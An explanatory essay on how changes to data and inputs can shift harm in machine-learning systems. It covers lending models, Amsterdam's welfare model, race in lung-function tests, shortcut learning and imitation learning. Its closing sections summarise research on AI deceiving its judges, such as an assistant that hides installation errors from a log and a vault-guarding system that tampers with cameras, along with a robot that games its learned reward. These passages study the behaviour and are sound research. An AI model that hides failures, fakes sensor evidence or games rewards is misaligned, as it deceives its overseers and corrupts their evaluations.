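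The test also depends heavily on the target. If a hospital treated spending as the legitimate target, an input that tracked spending equally well for Black and White patients would pass, even though spending understates Black patients' need for care. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite that case. They also note that in a huge dataset almost any remainder will have some detectable correlation with a protected characteristic, so somebody has to decide how much correlation to allow.

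### What happened in four real disputes

Amazon built an experimental model to rate job applicants, using CVs it had received over ten years, mostly from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the model marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Gillis thinks this probably happened because Amazon had mostly hired men. Amazon made the model ignore those terms but could not rule out that it would use others in the same way, and eventually abandoned the project. The edits changed a few inputs, but the model was still learning from the same past applications.

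Education data can also carry information about race. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. She alleged that one of its models used the average default rate at each applicant's college, and that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. The rate stood in for the applicant's own risk, so two people with the same income and debts could get different scores because students from one person's college had defaulted more often. The settlement requires Earnest to adopt written policies for its models and report on its compliance.

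The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees much of consumer lending, took a more favourable view of Upstart, a lender that has also used applicants' education. It sent Upstart a "no-action letter" in 2017 and extended the arrangement in 2020. Upstart had to compare its model with others and report how accurate it was for different groups. According to the bureau, the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one and charged 16% lower interest rates on average. These figures do not show what education contributed or whether every group gained. Upstart could keep both its inputs and its target, with the comparison as justification.

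In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley is suing over software whose inputs he doesn't know. Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and was turned down every time. He argues that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. A federal judge in California allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed in July 2024, and in May 2025 provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling found that the software discriminated or ordered any change to its inputs or target.

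A claim like Mobley's starts from the results because the applicant cannot see inside the system. Kim and Eisler (2026) argue that disparate-impact law suits algorithms for this reason. Courts developed it for decisions made in human minds, which are also hard to inspect, and an algorithm at least gives the person suing one identifiable practice to challenge.

### US lending law in late 2026

Federal law forbids discrimination in mortgage lending under the Fair Housing Act and in all kinds of credit under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Disparate treatment remains illegal under both, so a lender cannot use race as an input to its model.

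The law on disparate impact is less settled. For mortgages, the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. For other credit, the CFPB has removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this changes the agency's position but doesn't settle what the Act forbids. Courts have consistently found that the Act covers disparate impact.

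A borrower can therefore still sue, and states can act under their own laws, as Massachusetts did. But federal supervision had weakened even before the rule changed. The CFPB had said it would not pursue lending bias on statistical evidence alone, and President Trump had suggested in an executive order that disparate-impact liability is unconstitutional.

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about how US lenders check their models. Most said that routine visits from federal examiners did more than the fear of lawsuits to make lenders test for discrimination. The interviews took place before the rule changed and included nobody from smaller lenders, so they describe how large, closely supervised lenders behaved under the earlier system.

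### How lenders check their models

Lenders usually begin by checking a model's inputs for protected characteristics and obvious proxies. Some sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. Green variables have a clear connection with creditworthiness, yellow ones need more analysis, and red ones are banned. For higher-risk models, lenders also compare outcomes between groups, so they use both of the approaches that Gillis and Bartlett's team disagree about.

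Lenders need to know borrowers' race to make that comparison, but they generally record it only for mortgages. Many estimate it from surnames and addresses, a method the CFPB described in a white paper. A model that isn't given race can discriminate using the same kind of information that lenders use to check for discrimination. Testing mostly covers race and sex, partly because lenders have no comparable method for estimating characteristics such as disability.

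If a lender finds a gap, it is supposed to look for a less discriminatory model that performs about as well. The most common method is "drop-one" analysis, where the lender removes one input at a time and retrains. This can work if a single input causes most of the gap. But in the parcel company's model with 25 clues, dropping one would cut the women's penalty only from about 0.28 to 0.27. Several people told Black and colleagues that the method no longer suits complex models, and one called it "old school".

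A few lenders train thousands of models with different designs and choose the one with the smallest gap among those that lose no more than 1% or 2% in performance. They use race only to choose between the finished models, which made some legal departments more comfortable with the method.

Many lenders keep data on race away from the people who build their models, because they fear an accusation of disparate treatment. Some also keep the test results from them. One engineer said modellers were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another lender gave its modellers a tool that estimates bias but limited how often they could use it, because repeated results might let them work out the racial data.

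Even when a fairer model exists, business managers usually decide whether to use it. Some lenders accept no loss of performance. One outside supplier described modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Others doubted it was fair to reject an alternative for slightly lower accuracy when the same lender would let an existing model get 2.5% or 5% worse before retraining it.

A lender that keeps the original model, with the same inputs and target, often justifies it in a memo to regulators that lists the inputs, the test results and any alternatives it rejected. One lender counted a model as low risk if its predicted default rates for each group matched the group's past rates. Like checking the parcel company's model against its old ratings, this test would miss any bias in the records.

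## When does a data fix move the harm to someone else?

Lenders mostly test their models for bias by race and sex, so a change that reduces those biases could hurt other borrowers without anyone noticing. The parcel company had this problem when it switched to counting parcels, which was fairer to night staff but marked down workers who trained newcomers. Amsterdam had a similar problem with real welfare applicants.

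### Amsterdam's welfare check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators can ask for bank records and visit people at home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to decide which applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of the applications with serious errors.

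The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether the case had been "investigation-worthy". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the city admitted this label was open to interpretation. The model's 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

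The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It tested the first model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

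The city responded by reweighting the training data, which means changing how much each past case counts. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones were labeled "investigation-worthy". If each of those 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of those 40 as 1.25, both groups have a total of 50. The other 40 non-Western applicants then count as 1.25 each and the other 60 Western ones as 0.83, so they also total 50 in each group. The model then learns from data in which nationality and the label are unrelated.

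This changes what the model learns to predict, much as adding new labels would. It is a repair if past investigators applied the label to non-Western applicants too readily, but the city had no independent measure of whether they did.

In testing, reweighting removed most of the gap between nationalities. The city's own description in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and the pattern reversed:

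| | Caseworkers | First model, in testing | Reweighted model, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
| Sex wrongly flagged more often | Women | Men, by 14% | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was barely better at choosing them. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify such a biased algorithm. The project's manager said the city could not definitely say the model wasn't discriminating. Some of the team wanted another year to improve it, but the city went back to its caseworkers, who also made mistakes more often about women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis.

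The pilot does not prove that reweighting caused the reversal, because the applicants had changed too. The cut-off for flagging an application was also probably too low. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would have prevented the excess flags but finds the reversal harder to explain.

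The evidence of displacement is clearer for parents. The first model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the gap was wider in the reweighted model. The city had not checked parenthood at all. (It ran these analyses for the journalists, who could not see individual records, and it could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.)

The model did not receive nationality, so reweighting could affect the scores only through the 15 inputs. If the model learned to give less weight to inputs common among migrants, it may have relied more on others common among parents. Nobody has shown that this happened, but correcting one group's scores could plausibly hurt another group in this way.

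The fix also made the model less fair by another measure. The first model flagged 53.0% of non-Dutch applicants and 34.6% of Dutch applicants. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants, so 33% of its flags were wrong for non-Dutch applicants and 40% for Dutch applicants.

Suppose the city reduced wrongful flags for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7% without losing any correct ones. Flags on these applicants would then be wrong only 28% of the time, and the gap in reliability would grow from 6 percentage points to 12. Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting did widen this gap substantially. The city had chosen to equalise the burden of wrongful investigations, knowing that this was different from making every flag equally reliable.

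### Race in lung-function tests

Doctors test people's lungs by measuring how much air they can blow out and comparing the result with what they would expect from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Widely used equations that the Global Lung Function Initiative produced in 2012 also included race, and set a lower normal value for Black people than for White people. In 2022 the Initiative published a version without race based on the same data. The American Thoracic Society recommended the new version in 2023, according to *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*.

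If a Black veteran can blow out 2.1 litres of air in one second and the old equation predicts 2.8 litres for her, she is at 75% of normal. If the new equation predicts 3.1 litres, she is at 68%. Her lungs have not changed, but under US rules her disability rating could rise from 10% to 30%, and she would no longer qualify to be a firefighter.

Using national survey data, researchers estimated that if the whole United States switched equations, about 12.5 million people would get a different answer about whether their breathing was impaired. The table shows the net changes for Black and White people. Non-obstructive impairment means a low reading without signs of narrowed airways.

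| Estimated change | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Number with non-obstructive impairment | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Number whose lungs qualify them for firefighting | 754,000 fewer | 1.27 million more |
| Annual disability payments to veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

These numbers are rough. The firefighting estimate covers adults who work around dust or fumes, most of whom will never apply to be firefighters. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the study's estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*.

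Whether the new equations correct an error or move the harm depends on why the average readings differ. If healthy Black people have smaller lungs for harmless reasons, the new equations will show impairments that don't exist and keep fit people out of jobs. But some of the people researchers counted as healthy may have had undetected disease or damage from polluted air. In that case, the old equations treated the damage as normal, and the extra payments to Black veterans correct a mistake.

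Researchers cannot use the breathing tests to distinguish these explanations, just as the spending records could not show what caused the gap between postcodes. Doctors could check the disputed kidney equations against directly measured filtration, but the lung equations define what counts as a normal measurement. Researchers therefore have to look at other signs of disease.

*Lung Function Trajectory* cites evidence that a low reading has similar implications for a person's risk of death whatever their race. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* compared the equations using chest scans and reports of breathlessness, and found no advantage from including race. In the national study, the two versions also predicted symptoms, hospital admissions and deaths about equally well, with AUCs differing by at most about 0.01.

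*Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* seems to support the opposite conclusion, but it appears to assume that the equation with race is correct, which is the question at issue. It reports that when an equation without race found a restrictive pattern, a sign of small lung volume, in Black people, 90% of those findings were false alarms. It appears to count a finding as false whenever the equation with race gives a different result.

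The old equations probably hid some disease in Black patients, but that does not show that the new cut-offs are right. With the usual cut-off, the new equations generally caught more of the Black patients who had or developed health problems, but they also raised more false alarms. Among White and Hispanic patients, they generally missed more of those with health problems but raised fewer false alarms.

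Even an accurate correction can hurt someone. Surgeons who see a lower reading may be less willing to remove a Black patient's lung cancer. Their reluctance could spare the patient complications or deny the patient a cure. Disability payments should depend on how impaired a person is, while surgery should depend on whether the patient is likely to benefit, so a change that improves one decision could make the other worse.

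Correcting the equation also does not undo past decisions. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts underway to end race based lung function assessments* describes a call by doctors and researchers to compensate for harm to patients whose impairment the old equations may have underestimated.

### When one shortcut replaces another

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but that people don't want the model to use. The parcel company's training college was one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a model has two shortcuts and researchers try to remove only one.

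The researchers made pictures of cars and trained models to classify each car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. Each picture had an urban or country background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each matched the type of car in 95% of the training pictures but only half of the test pictures.

One remedy was to discard training pictures until every combination of car type and background was equally common, so that the background no longer predicted the label. The researchers also balanced car type against the objects, and then against both cues together.

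| Cue balanced in training | Accuracy on pictures like the original training data | Drop when only the background misleads | Drop when only the object misleads | Drop when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97.6% | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Background | 92.6% | None | 36.4 points | 35.8 points |
| Object | 93.1% | 60.2 points | None | 62.4 points |
| Both | 71.1% | 4.7 points | 0.3 points | 6.3 points |

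Balancing the background made the model rely about three times as much on the object, and balancing the object made it rely about four times as much on the background. A developer who tested only the balanced cue would have thought the fix had fully worked. Balancing both worked much better but left only about 1% of the training pictures, which probably explains the low accuracy.

When both cues were misleading, however, balancing the background cut the drop in accuracy roughly in half, so the fix did more than move the problem. People who care only about that case would prefer the new model, but anyone whose pictures had ordinary backgrounds and unusual objects would be worse off.

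Li and colleagues also found displacement in a standard collection of photographs. Many of its training pictures of cardboard boxes had a Chinese watermark, so models learned to associate the watermark with boxes. Adding copies with altered textures made a model rely less on texture but more on the watermark.

Later research suggests that shortcuts compete. *MiMu* (2025) reports that a model relied heavily on backgrounds when they were the only shortcut, but less when the pictures also had watermarks. If shortcuts do compete, suppressing one could make a model rely more on another.

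*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) used the car pictures again and found that ordinary training still led to a drop of 61.4 points when both cues were misleading. EIIL, a method that tries to identify shortcuts automatically, had more than doubled the reliance on objects in one of Li and colleagues' tests, but it hardly changed the reliance on either cue in the new tests. Whether a fix shifts reliance from one cue to another therefore seems to depend on the details of training.

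Peel, a new method that works from a hand-made list of shortcuts, reduced the drops in accuracy to 0.5 points for backgrounds, 2.1 for objects and zero for both together. It kept accuracy at 97.3% on pictures like the training data. Developers can remove several shortcuts at once without losing much accuracy if they know which shortcuts to look for.

That is harder with language models, where the possible shortcuts are less obvious. The 2024 survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* lists the interaction of several shortcuts as a problem for future research. Language models can also stop behaving badly on ordinary prompts but still do so when a prompt contains cues from their training.

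### What makes displacement more likely

Some fixes can only help one person by taking something from another. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a university has a fixed number of places, admitting more students from one group means admitting fewer from the others.

The lung equations had this effect on transplants. Researchers recalculated the 2020 US waiting list without race, and found that Black and Asian patients would move up by an average of 21 places while White and Hispanic patients would move down by about 4. Of the 1,399 people on the list, 611 would move even though their own scores stayed the same. (The ranking system introduced in 2023 no longer uses these breathing tests.)

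Amsterdam's model flagged everyone above a cut-off, with no fixed number of investigations, so the city could in principle have protected migrants without flagging more parents. The harm more likely moved because several inputs could carry overlapping information about an applicant's circumstances. As with the cars, a model that loses one useful clue may rely more on another.

A developer is also more likely to miss the new harm if they check only the groups that prompted the fix. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned before the pilot that equal results for migrants overall could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of those in particular postcodes.

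Developers can check more groups than Amsterdam did, but checking every combination of characteristics soon becomes impractical. Eight yes-or-no characteristics produce 256 possible groups, which would leave an average of about six applications per group in the city's pilot, too few to check them all.

### Levelling down

Equalising results between groups can also hurt one group without helping anyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down" and argue that common fairness methods often cause it.

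Suppose 100 Black and 100 White patients will develop lung cancer, and a screening model flags 60 of the Black patients and 80 of the White ones. The hospital lowers the cut-off for Black patients until the model flags 70 of them, and decides that going further would cause too many unnecessary scans. It could close the remaining gap by raising the cut-off for White patients until the model flags only 70 of them. Ten more White patients would then miss the chance of early treatment, and no Black patient would be better off.

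Fairness software can produce this result because it usually searches for the most accurate model that gives both groups equal results. Changing a prediction reduces accuracy least when the prediction is uncertain, and both groups have such borderline cases. The software therefore loses less accuracy by no longer flagging some borderline White patients than by flagging more Black patients whom the model rates as very likely to be healthy.

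Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard examples for two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. In both, the software closed the gap between groups partly by making results worse for the group that had been doing better. Developers often report only the size of the gap, which hides this loss.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead, such as catching at least 75% of cancers. To meet it, the hospital would have to improve results for Black patients, and lowering results for White patients would not help.

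A common minimum of 75% would still allow the model to catch fewer cancers in White patients than the 80% it already catches. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that rules based on a minimum can lead to levelling down, because the share of people who reach the minimum could fall in every group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes combining equality with a separate minimum for each group. If the minimum for White patients were 80%, the hospital could not close the gap at their expense.

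A fix cannot protect everyone in this way when places are scarce and it is meant to redistribute them. Goethals and colleagues agree that levelling down, or hurting one group only to make the numbers equal, is wrong, but argue that limited resources often require rebalancing. If a hospital can offer only a fixed number of scans, it can reduce the harm to the worse-off group by giving it some of the other group's scans. Goethals and colleagues prove that, if more scans always reduce a group's harm, minimising the harm to the worst-off group makes the harms equal. Leaving scans unused to reach the same equality would be levelling down.

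Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that are not needed to help the worse-off group, so their objection does not apply to this kind of redistribution. In the hospital simulation by Obermeyer's team, for example, every place a White patient lost went to a sicker Black patient, and the programme was meant for the sickest people.

The harm to parents in Amsterdam is much harder to defend. To justify it as redistribution, the city would have had to show that parents could better bear wrongful investigations, or that no other version of the model could protect migrants without flagging more parents. Either would have required first checking how the model treated parents.

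## Does seeing more help a system that learns from people?

A model that drives a car affects its own later inputs, unlike Amsterdam's model, which had no influence over which applications arrived next. If the driving model brakes late, its cameras soon show a different scene. In such systems, an extra input can do harm even when every label is correct.

Developers often train these systems by imitation. They record an expert at work, then train a model to predict the expert's action from what the expert could see. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, is ordinary prediction with the expert's action as the label.

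### The brake light

More information can make a driving model worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two hypothetical models that learn from the same recordings of a driver. One sees the view through the windscreen and the dashboard below it, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard blacked out. The first model learns to brake when the light is on, while the second learns to brake when a pedestrian steps out. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the second drives well.

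A car that followed the rule "brake if the light is already on" would never start to brake, yet the rule can appear very accurate. If the camera takes ten pictures a second and the driver brakes for two seconds out of every twenty, the rule is wrong for one picture when the driver starts braking and one when the driver stops. It is right for the other 198 of every 200 pictures, or 99%.

De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the model's inputs in tests on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, this action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Models that received it needed many more demonstrations to do as well as models without it, or never caught up. In Pong, the model with the extra number was better at predicting the expert's moves in recordings not used in training, but earned less reward when it played.

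Another experiment used cars in a realistic video game. A model that received the car's recent path predicted the driver's actions better than one that did not. But when it drove, it covered only about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, though collision counts varied a lot.

Their remedy is intervention, which means changing something deliberately and watching the result. If a researcher switched the brake light on by hand, the driver would not brake, so the light cannot be the cause of braking. In practice, the method works in three steps:

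1. Split what the model sees into n separate features. Each one may or may not be a cause of the expert's actions, which gives 2ⁿ possible sets of causes.
2. Train one network while hiding features at random, so that it can act on any of these sets.
3. Let the network play using different sets, and move towards the sets that earn the highest total reward.

This identified the true causes within tens of attempts on the two control tasks and improved play in all three Atari games. As an alternative to the third step, the researchers asked the expert what to do when different sets led to different actions. That helped in the control tasks but not in the Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect proxy for playing well.

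Both versions of the method add information that the recordings lack. One adds the reward from playing, and the other adds new answers from the expert. The method also needs features that separate causes from irrelevant signs. It did worse on one control task when the researchers scrambled the inputs so that each number mixed the two.

### Confused causes or unfamiliar situations?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) accepts that these failures occur but disputes the explanation. It argues that nothing in these experiments confounds cause and effect in the statistical sense, because the model's inputs include everything that influenced the expert. The braking recordings contain pictures in which the light is off and the driver brakes for a pedestrian. A flexible model with enough of these pictures would learn to brake for pedestrians.

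One explanation for an imitating model's failures is covariate shift, a difference between the situations in its training data and those it encounters in use. The model causes this shift itself, because one mistake takes it into a situation the expert it imitates never got into, where it is more likely to make another.

If a model errs in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters, its total mistakes over a task of T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε instead of Tε. With an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, a model that always recovered would make about one mistake, while one that never recovered could make that mistake early and get nearly all the remaining steps wrong.

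The diagnosis matters because it determines which data would help. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- If the model is flexible enough to copy the expert exactly, more recordings are enough.
- If it cannot copy the expert exactly, but the recordings include some examples of every situation it might reach, the developer can run it in a simulator and give more weight to the situations it actually reaches.
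- If the expert never entered some of those situations, somebody has to ask the expert what to do there.

"Feedback in Imitation Learning: The Three Regimes of Covariate Shift" reports that popular test tasks are of the easiest kind, and that plain behavioural cloning does very well on them when the model is unrestricted. This is a good reason to be cautious about the evidence for causal confusion. It is less reassuring for someone with a fixed set of recordings, because training could still produce a model that brakes whenever the brake light is on.

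Spencer and colleagues also concede that de Haan's team would be right if a cause were truly hidden. For example, a driver might choose routes partly from radio traffic reports that the recordings leave out. The model then learns an average of what the driver did after good and bad reports, and that average goes wrong when traffic patterns change. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) explains that giving some recordings more weight cannot fix this, because the error is in what the model learned to do in each visible situation, whatever the mix of situations. In the paper's route-choice example, two models with this fault scored 0.72 and 0.69 under training conditions, against 0.75 for the expert, so an ordinary test would hardly reveal the fault.

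### When copying is the exact solution

A robotics paper from November 2026 describes an input that causes trouble in a different way. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, wanted to improve large robot models without retraining them. They leave the large model alone and train a small one to add a correction to its movements. When the robot goes wrong, a human operator takes over, and the small model learns from the label

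correction = operator's action − large model's action.

Telling the small model what the large one is about to do seems natural, but it lets the small model cancel the large model's action. Suppose the large model is about to move the arm 3 cm to the right and the operator moves it only 1 cm, so the label is the difference, −2. A small model that receives the 3 as an input can output −3 to cancel it, and then only has to predict the operator's 1 cm on its own.

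Guo and colleagues prove that this makes the two training problems equivalent. Every rule that corrects the large model has a counterpart that imitates the operator from scratch and makes exactly the same errors, and vice versa. The small model can convert one rule into the other by adding or subtracting a number it already has. It therefore has to learn the operator's whole job from a handful of takeovers, without benefiting from the large model's skill.

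Their solution is to withhold the large model's action and tell the small model only how big the planned movement is. In simulated tests, the robot had to stick a soft pad onto a target area:

| System | Pad touched the correct target | Average overlap with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| With a correction model that receives the large model's action | 40.0% | 50.9% |
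| With a correction model that does not receive it | 95.0% | 80.4% |

The tests were small, and the extra input did not make everything worse, since the average overlap still rose. Guo and colleagues write that no amount of data removes the shortcut. That is true, but more data may still reduce the harm. With enough takeovers and a large enough second model, imitating the operator from scratch could work well, though it would defeat the purpose of having the large model.

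### Accurate reward models that reward the wrong behaviour

A reward model copies people's judgements instead of their actions. Irrelevant inputs are more dangerous here because the developer then trains another system to score as highly as possible on the reward model.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching a patient's itch. They defined the true reward for each task and used it to label which of two recorded attempts was better, so the labels were sound, unlike the spending records that made extra features harmful in the hospital case.

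The reward model gives each attempt a score, r, and training adjusts the scores to fit the comparisons using the formula

P(B is preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

With 52,326 comparisons, the reward models predicted new comparisons very well. The robots that learned from them did badly:

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
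|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The robots had not simply failed to learn. In the reaching task, the robot trained on the learned reward averaged 45.0 on that reward, while the robot trained on the true reward averaged only 3.4 on it. The higher-scoring robot folded its arm and spun very fast.

In the recorded attempts, speed had a slight positive correlation with the true reward, and the reward model had learned this correlation. Such a small error rarely affects a comparison. If the learned score were the true reward plus 0.05 times the speed, and recorded speeds ran from 0 to 2, the extra term would add at most 0.1. But a robot that learned to spin at a speed of 100 would gain 5 points from it. The problem cannot be found with the test comparisons because they contain no such robot.

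Tien and colleagues then removed features that did not affect the true reward, such as the angles and speeds of the robot's joints. With 7,140 comparisons, performance on the reaching task improved almost linearly as they removed more of these features. Removing them did not help on the feeding task, where the main error involved a feature that did affect the true reward. Most recorded attempts had approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the reward model had learned that moving the spoon further back was always better. As a result, the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and even behind the patient's head.

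Other inputs were essential to the reward model. Hiding information about the food from the feeding reward model cut the robot's success rate from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing that information either, so only the reward model needed it.

In the scratching task, the researchers tried more comparisons, a larger reward model and fewer irrelevant features, but the robot still failed. Performance rose sharply when they added one feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched successfully. In principle, the reward model could have worked this out from the forces and positions it already received, but it did not. The improvement came from a person who knew what information mattered and supplied it in a usable form.

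Irrelevant features are harder to remove with language models, because a reward model usually reads the whole text. The rubric-based reward models described earlier are one way to remove them. But Gaebler and colleagues tested these models with biased judgements, so we cannot tell from their results how much irrelevant features matter in a language model's reward when the judgements are sound.

### Too many features or too few?

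An older simulation seems to recommend the opposite of removing features. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that tries to learn what its owner wants. At each step, the owner orders one of ten actions but sometimes chooses badly. The robot assumes that an action's value to the owner is a weighted sum of its features,

value = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d,

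where each φ is a feature of the action and each θ is how much the owner cares about it. The robot estimates the θs from past orders, then takes the action with the highest estimated value. It disobeys if that is not the action the owner ordered. When its estimates are good, this corrects the owner's mistakes.

A robot whose model included irrelevant features still did better than one that always obeyed, and its weights for those features approached zero as it received more orders. A robot whose model lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

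Suppose an owner keeps ordering decaffeinated coffee from a robot that considers only price and speed. If ordinary coffee is cheaper and quicker to make, no weights on price and speed can explain the orders. The robot will treat them as mistakes and keep bringing ordinary coffee. More orders will not help, because the robot has no way to represent what the owner cares about.

Milli and colleagues conclude that surplus features are much safer than missing ones, whereas Tien and colleagues found surplus features very harmful. The results probably differ because the two simulations worked differently. Milli's team drew every feature independently at random, so irrelevant features had no lasting correlation with relevant ones. Their robot also chose from ten random actions at a time, so it could not seek out extreme ones. In Tien's reaching task, speed was correlated with success, and the robot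 could spin as fast as its motors allowed. A surplus feature therefore seems much more dangerous when the recordings are unbalanced and the system can push the feature far beyond its recorded range.

Milli and colleagues also found a way for the robot to detect missing features. Some set of weights will usually make a given order the best choice, so a robot that fits its weights to a single order should nearly always agree with it. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often it agrees with each one after fitting its weights to it. If it often disagrees, it probably lacks a relevant feature, so it keeps obeying. In the simulation, this test improved results when features were missing and barely worsened them when none were.

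### Judges who cannot see everything

Sometimes the people judging a system lack information they need, even though the system itself has all it needs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software while a person judges its work from a log. The assistant can run the installation normally or redirect any error messages away from the log. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the judge cannot tell whether the assistant didn't try to install the software or tried, failed and hid the error.

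Some invented values illustrate what training would reward. A successful installation is worth 10, no attempt is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to fix. Half of all attempts succeed. A judge who sees nothing in the log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure, and so values the result at −3.

| Behaviour | True average value | Average value according to the judge |
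|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Do not install | 0 | −3.0 |

Training on this judge's comparisons teaches the assistant to hide errors. Showing errors would score higher only if the judge thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 83%.

Lang and colleagues prove a result for cases where the same events always produce the same log. If the behaviour that looks best to the judge is not really the best, then compared with the best behaviour it must have one or both of two faults, deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the system looks better by making the judge overestimate it more. In overjustification, the system sacrifices real value to avoid being underestimated. For example, an assistant might fill the log with pages of unwanted detail to convince a sceptical judge that it did the work. Telling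 judges to be more suspicious can therefore replace one fault with the other.

A developer who knew exactly what the judge believed could try to correct for those beliefs. This can work, but in some cases even unlimited comparisons don't reveal how much the judge values each outcome. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. If the judge thinks both are equally likely and values that log at 10, the two outcomes could each be worth 10, or one could be worth 8 and the other 12. The comparisons fit both possibilities equally well because, as with the arrest records, the data contain only a combination of the two numbers that the developer needs to separate. If hiding is worth 12, the assistant should hide the error.

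In four small simulations, ordinary training always produced the wrong behaviour. Training that accounted for the judge's limited view produced the right behaviour in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

More inputs would not help the assistant here, because it already sees everything. Showing the judge more could help, since the judge's comparisons are the labels. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few judgements based on a full view with many based on a partial view, which are easier to collect.

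### Why more cameras may not be enough

If judges make mistakes because they see too little, developers could install more sensors. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why they do not want to rely on this.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses a sequence whose predicted video people would rate highly. Some of these sequences protect the diamond, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce video that looks just as good.

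Extra cameras make tampering harder. Suppose protecting the diamond takes 10 units of effort and faking one camera's picture takes 2. Faking is the easier way to get a good rating when there is one camera, but with six it takes 12 units, so protecting the diamond becomes easier. The ratings still depend on what the cameras show, though. A more capable system might be able to fake each picture with 1 unit of effort, or find the one computer that stores all six. Faking would then be easier again under the same reward.

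Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent sensors, but they object to relying on them, because the sensors might fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan. They also consider it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

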